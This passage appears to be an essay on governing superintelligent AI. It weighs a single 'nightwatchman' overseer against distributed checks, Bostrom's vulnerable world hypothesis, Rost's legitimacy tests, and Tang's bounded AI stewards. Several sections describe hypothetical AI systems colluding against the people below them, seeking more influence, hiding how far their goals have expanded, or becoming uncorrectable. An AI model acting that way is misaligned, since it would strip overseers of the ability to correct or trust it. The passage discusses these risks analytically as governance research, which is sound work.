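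The code could last indefinitely, so if it prohibits too much and is hard to change, it could end moral and social progress. But someone will evade a code that prohibits too little, or rewrite one that is easy to change. Forethought would delay settlement until people have thought carefully about the code, and would let legitimate authorities update it, perhaps through a vote of everyone. But as the universe expands, updates will stop reaching the most distant colonies, and their nightwatchmen will presumably keep enforcing the last version they received.

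If every colony's nightwatchman has the same design, one bug could endanger all the colonies at once. Using different designs would reduce this danger, but each nightwatchman guards its colony alone, so one bad design could let a colony destroy everything within its reach. Variety therefore adds risk here, unlike in a group of invoice checkers, where any one of them can stop a payment.

Having a nightwatchman would rule out some futures. People who care most about privacy or self-government might consider any colony worse with one, since the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site. Forethought would reserve the strictest surveillance for the worst dangers and tolerate some tax evasion. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, though nobody would then prevent cruelty within each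 galaxy.

Forethought would not trust any present government with such power. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. The proposal therefore assumes that someone has already solved much of the alignment problem.

### Restraint loses to competition

The race for stars resembles the fishing story by Bariach and Law, in which ninety boats turn back to protect whales and ten come home with a catch. Suppose that after each warning, a fifth of the captains who turned back decide to fish next time. The number turning back falls from 90 to 72, then 58, then 46, so by the fourth warning most of the fleet is fishing among the whales. The same could happen even if no captain changed their mind, because those who fish can afford to buy more boats.

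A harbourmaster with authority only over the harbour could solve this problem by fining the ten boats. Bariach and Law themselves want to improve the conditions under which agents meet, which doesn't require a single ruler.

The case for a final authority becomes stronger if AI agents can move from one overseer to another. A strict overseer then loses business to a lenient one, so overseers, like the agents, are tempted to put their own gain ahead of the common interest. They can agree on shared rules, but someone has to enforce the agreement. A defender of a single authority can argue that only an enforcer with no competitors would end the problem.

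The strict harbours can also refuse fish from any harbour that won't impose the fine. This can work if the strict harbours make up enough of the market and the whales can survive some illegal fishing in the meantime.

### When one actor is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers dangers where even a few exceptions are too many. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, for beneficial inventions, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons have not been a black ball, partly because they require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even in his optimistic version, governments lose many cities despite imposing strict surveillance and banning glass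 production.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, and no mechanism reliably solves global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

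Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a serious problem for distributed checks because many of them rely on deterrence. A deposit or a fine won't deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because some of these weapons would need only one attacker.

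He concludes that protecting a vulnerable world in general would require much stronger global governance, and policing that could intercept almost anyone preparing an attack. One example he describes is a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI software watches for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. At about $140 per person per year, the tags would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

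Bostrom does not claim that such a system would be worth having overall, and says he has left out almost all of its disadvantages. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance. Forethought compares the surveillance it proposes to the freedom tag, but hopes to monitor only large-scale industry.

Bostrom's argument requires control over every territory, but not necessarily a single ruler. Several states could each police their own citizens if they could reliably deal with a state that refused. But the more destructive the weapon, the less time they would have to persuade that state.

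A single authority would also be poor protection against some black balls. Bostrom describes some with hidden dangers, which even a well-coordinated world would use because it expected more good than harm. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. An authority that nobody can challenge could make a similar mistake, and critics who spotted it could not force the authority to wait.

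### Comparing the risks

Suppose twenty actors, such as companies or states, could each cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% a year.

If distributed checks stop nine attempts in ten, each actor's chance falls to 0.1% and the total to about 2% a year. But the actors get a new chance every year, so over a decade the total is

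1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Now suppose that one overseer stops every attempt but has a 5% chance of being fatally flawed from the start. If the flaw exists, it causes a catastrophe in the first year. The overseer is more dangerous than the distributed checks for two years and safer from the third year on. Changing the assumptions can reverse this result:

| Arrangement | Risk over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
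|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Checks that stop 9 attempts in 10 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Checks that stop 39 attempts in 40 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Checks that stop 9 in 10 at first, with the share they miss halving each year | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Overseer with a single 5% chance of a fatal flaw | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same overseer, with a further 0.5% chance each year of going wrong | 5% | 10% | 42% |

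The overseer does well mainly because it faces its risk only once, which is realistic only if nobody can corrupt, hack or badly update it later. An overseer that accepts new rules gives attackers repeated chances to tamper with it, but one that accepts none can't correct a mistake in its code.

The distributed checks do badly mainly because they never improve. If people learn quickly enough from each attempt that the share they miss halves every year, the total risk never rises above about 4%. But attackers also learn, and may find new methods faster than the checks improve.

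The calculation also treats the twenty actors as independent. If they all used one model and always went wrong together, the risk without checks would be 1% a year instead of 18%. But checkers built on the same model might miss the danger, so the checks could stop far fewer than nine in ten attempts.

All of these figures are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance that a superintelligent overseer is fatally flawed. If that chance were above 18%, the original distributed checks would be safer for the whole decade. The table also leaves out the Foresight Institute's worry that trying to build such an overseer could start a war.

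### Six tests of legitimate rule

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a milder arrangement than the nightwatchman, in which a superintelligent authority has one defined job, such as verifying that states are keeping a treaty. People can suspend or replace the authority, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. The authority still fails four of six tests for structural reasons, meaning that no design within these terms would remove the problems.

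| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, because people may be unable to follow its reasoning even with full access to it |
| Accountability | Others can see what it does, question it and penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, because it would have to accept limits that it could overcome |
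| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so it cannot interfere as it pleases | Fails, because its superior ability gives it that power even if it never uses it |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, because it does almost everything better and people keep giving it more to do |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Fails, because everything depends on one system |

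Rost thinks that better design might solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory. The authority also fails on accountability and corrigibility, because both depend on solving technical problems that remain open for systems this capable.

The tests also fail together when an authority is far more capable than everyone who checks it. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to a legislature that can change its leadership. Legislators can use these powers sensibly because they and their advisers can judge whether inflation is on target. If nobody can judge an authority's work, explanations, questions and penalties all become less useful at once.

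Rost considers the objection that the result was inevitable. The tests come from democratic theory, which assumes that people can roughly understand their rulers, so a ruler that by definition exceeds human understanding was likely to fail. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it only partly answers the objection, because none of those institutions is superintelligent.

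Supporters of a single authority could also accept Rost's findings but say that survival matters more than legitimacy. Bostrom argues that people who value their country's sovereignty might still reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. If the danger is real and nothing milder would prevent it, an illegitimate authority may be the lesser evil.

The nightwatchman's short list of duties would help it satisfy subsidiarity, if the guarantees Forethought wants are possible. It would do worse on corrigibility, because its colony could never remove it. People who can't follow an authority's reasoning can sometimes judge it by its record, but they would learn little from the nightwatchman's record. If no vacuum decay occurs, they can't tell whether the nightwatchman prevented it or nobody tried to cause it.

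Rost suggests having several superintelligent systems with different objectives check one another. This would apply distributed checks at the highest level, but would work only if the systems had different weaknesses and did not collude against the people below them.

### Local stewards with narrow concerns

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes having no AI system at the top. In a University of Oxford podcast (2025), Tang and Caroline Green call their approach the 6-Pack of Care. It draws on care ethics, which starts from people's relationships and needs instead of universal rules or the best overall outcome. The six parts are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis.

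A commenter on Tang's *Plurality and 6pack.care* (2025) quotes an example from the project's website in which a city sets up a chatbot after a flood to help people apply for emergency cash. People describe their needs in their own languages, and the team keeps disagreements visible, such as the different kinds of proof that renters and homeowners need. Each contributor can see how the city used their words and can report a misunderstanding.

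Symbiosis is the part that deals with power. Tang compares local AI stewards to kami, the spirits of particular places in the Japanese Shinto tradition. A river's guardian cares for the river and has no ambition to run the forest. Tang proposes explicit limits rather than relying on an AI system to stay modest by nature. Its makers would cap its resources and give it an expiry date, stewards would agree not to expand, and any wider role would need new democratic approval. Stewards would follow shared rules where their work overlapped and pass a problem upwards only when they couldn't solve it locally.

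Tang's evidence comes mostly from public deliberation in Taiwan. In one case, citizens used AI tools to help draft measures against online deepfake investment scams. The measures won more than 85% support across party lines, and the legislature passed amendments within months. This shows that people can agree on rules for a technology without a superintelligent ruler. But the measures took effect because Taiwan has a state that can enforce its laws, so the case doesn't show how stewards would restrain one another without one.

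### Whether cooperation among many is stable

In an October 2025 conversation, Plex and Tang discussed whether a world of such stewards could last. Plex, who has worked on AI safety for about ten years, called boundedness "an unstable property". Plex expects a capable system with some control over its own development to seek more influence. Its owners may want this too, because a system that can build a billion-dollar company by itself earns more than one that only looks after a river.

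Rules requiring AI systems to care for people might not help for long. Plex illustrated this with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run enormous ships with people on board. If the Minds competed for power and had to keep 100,000 people on each ship, the winners would be those that used the fewest resources to do it. Tang compared this to satisfying a rule about keeping a garden by putting out plastic plants.

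Tang answered that people have given up profitable technologies before. Manufacturers stopped making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Plex replied that manufacturers had fairly good and cheap replacements, and that nobody has held back a technology as valuable as advanced AI. Tang pointed out that the replacements were still underdeveloped when countries agreed on a deadline, and that the deadline made companies invest in them.

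The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that restraint doesn't always lose to competition, but weaker evidence about a danger that one actor can cause alone. The ozone layer could survive a few factories cheating for a while, which gave governments time to find them. If one hidden AI project could cause an irreversible catastrophe, near-universal compliance would not be enough. Plex also thinks it is much easier to conceal how far a system has moved towards unlimited goals than to detect it.

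Tang and Plex disagree about how many major players must cooperate. Plex thinks one large defector would probably ruin the arrangement. Tang thinks the rest could keep a defector under control, especially if technology makes defence easier than attack.

Forethought also discusses a world where defence is easier, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Strong defences would protect Tang's communities from conquest, but they would also protect a community that tortures its own members, and they would be useless against something like vacuum decay. Defence therefore makes cooperation more stable only against dangers that a community can keep outside its borders.

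A reader of *Plurality and 6pack.care* raised the same difficulty by imagining a community whose AI system has persuaded all its members to support mass torture. The reader asked whether other communities would have the right to invade it, cut off its supplies or block the sunlight from its solar panels, and what would stop a cruel community from claiming the same right against a kind one. Tang's federation would need rules for such cases and enough combined force to apply them.

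A federation with those powers would have the final word on a few matters, even though no single member ruled it. Plex regards the Culture as a singleton in this sense, because its Minds share enough values to unite against any Mind that does something terrible. Tang agreed that a community needs some way to punish a powerful outsider that ignores its rules. They disagreed more about whether people could build such a system before AI systems become too powerful to restrain.

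According to the transcript on SayIt, Tang hoped that a well-coordinated humanity would stop developing more powerful AI if it found that the next step could not be made safe. Plex agreed that this would count as success, but still expected that a stable world with very powerful AI would first need a theory of alignment that works at any level of capability. Plex considered Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches because it could help people find that theory or a way around the problem.
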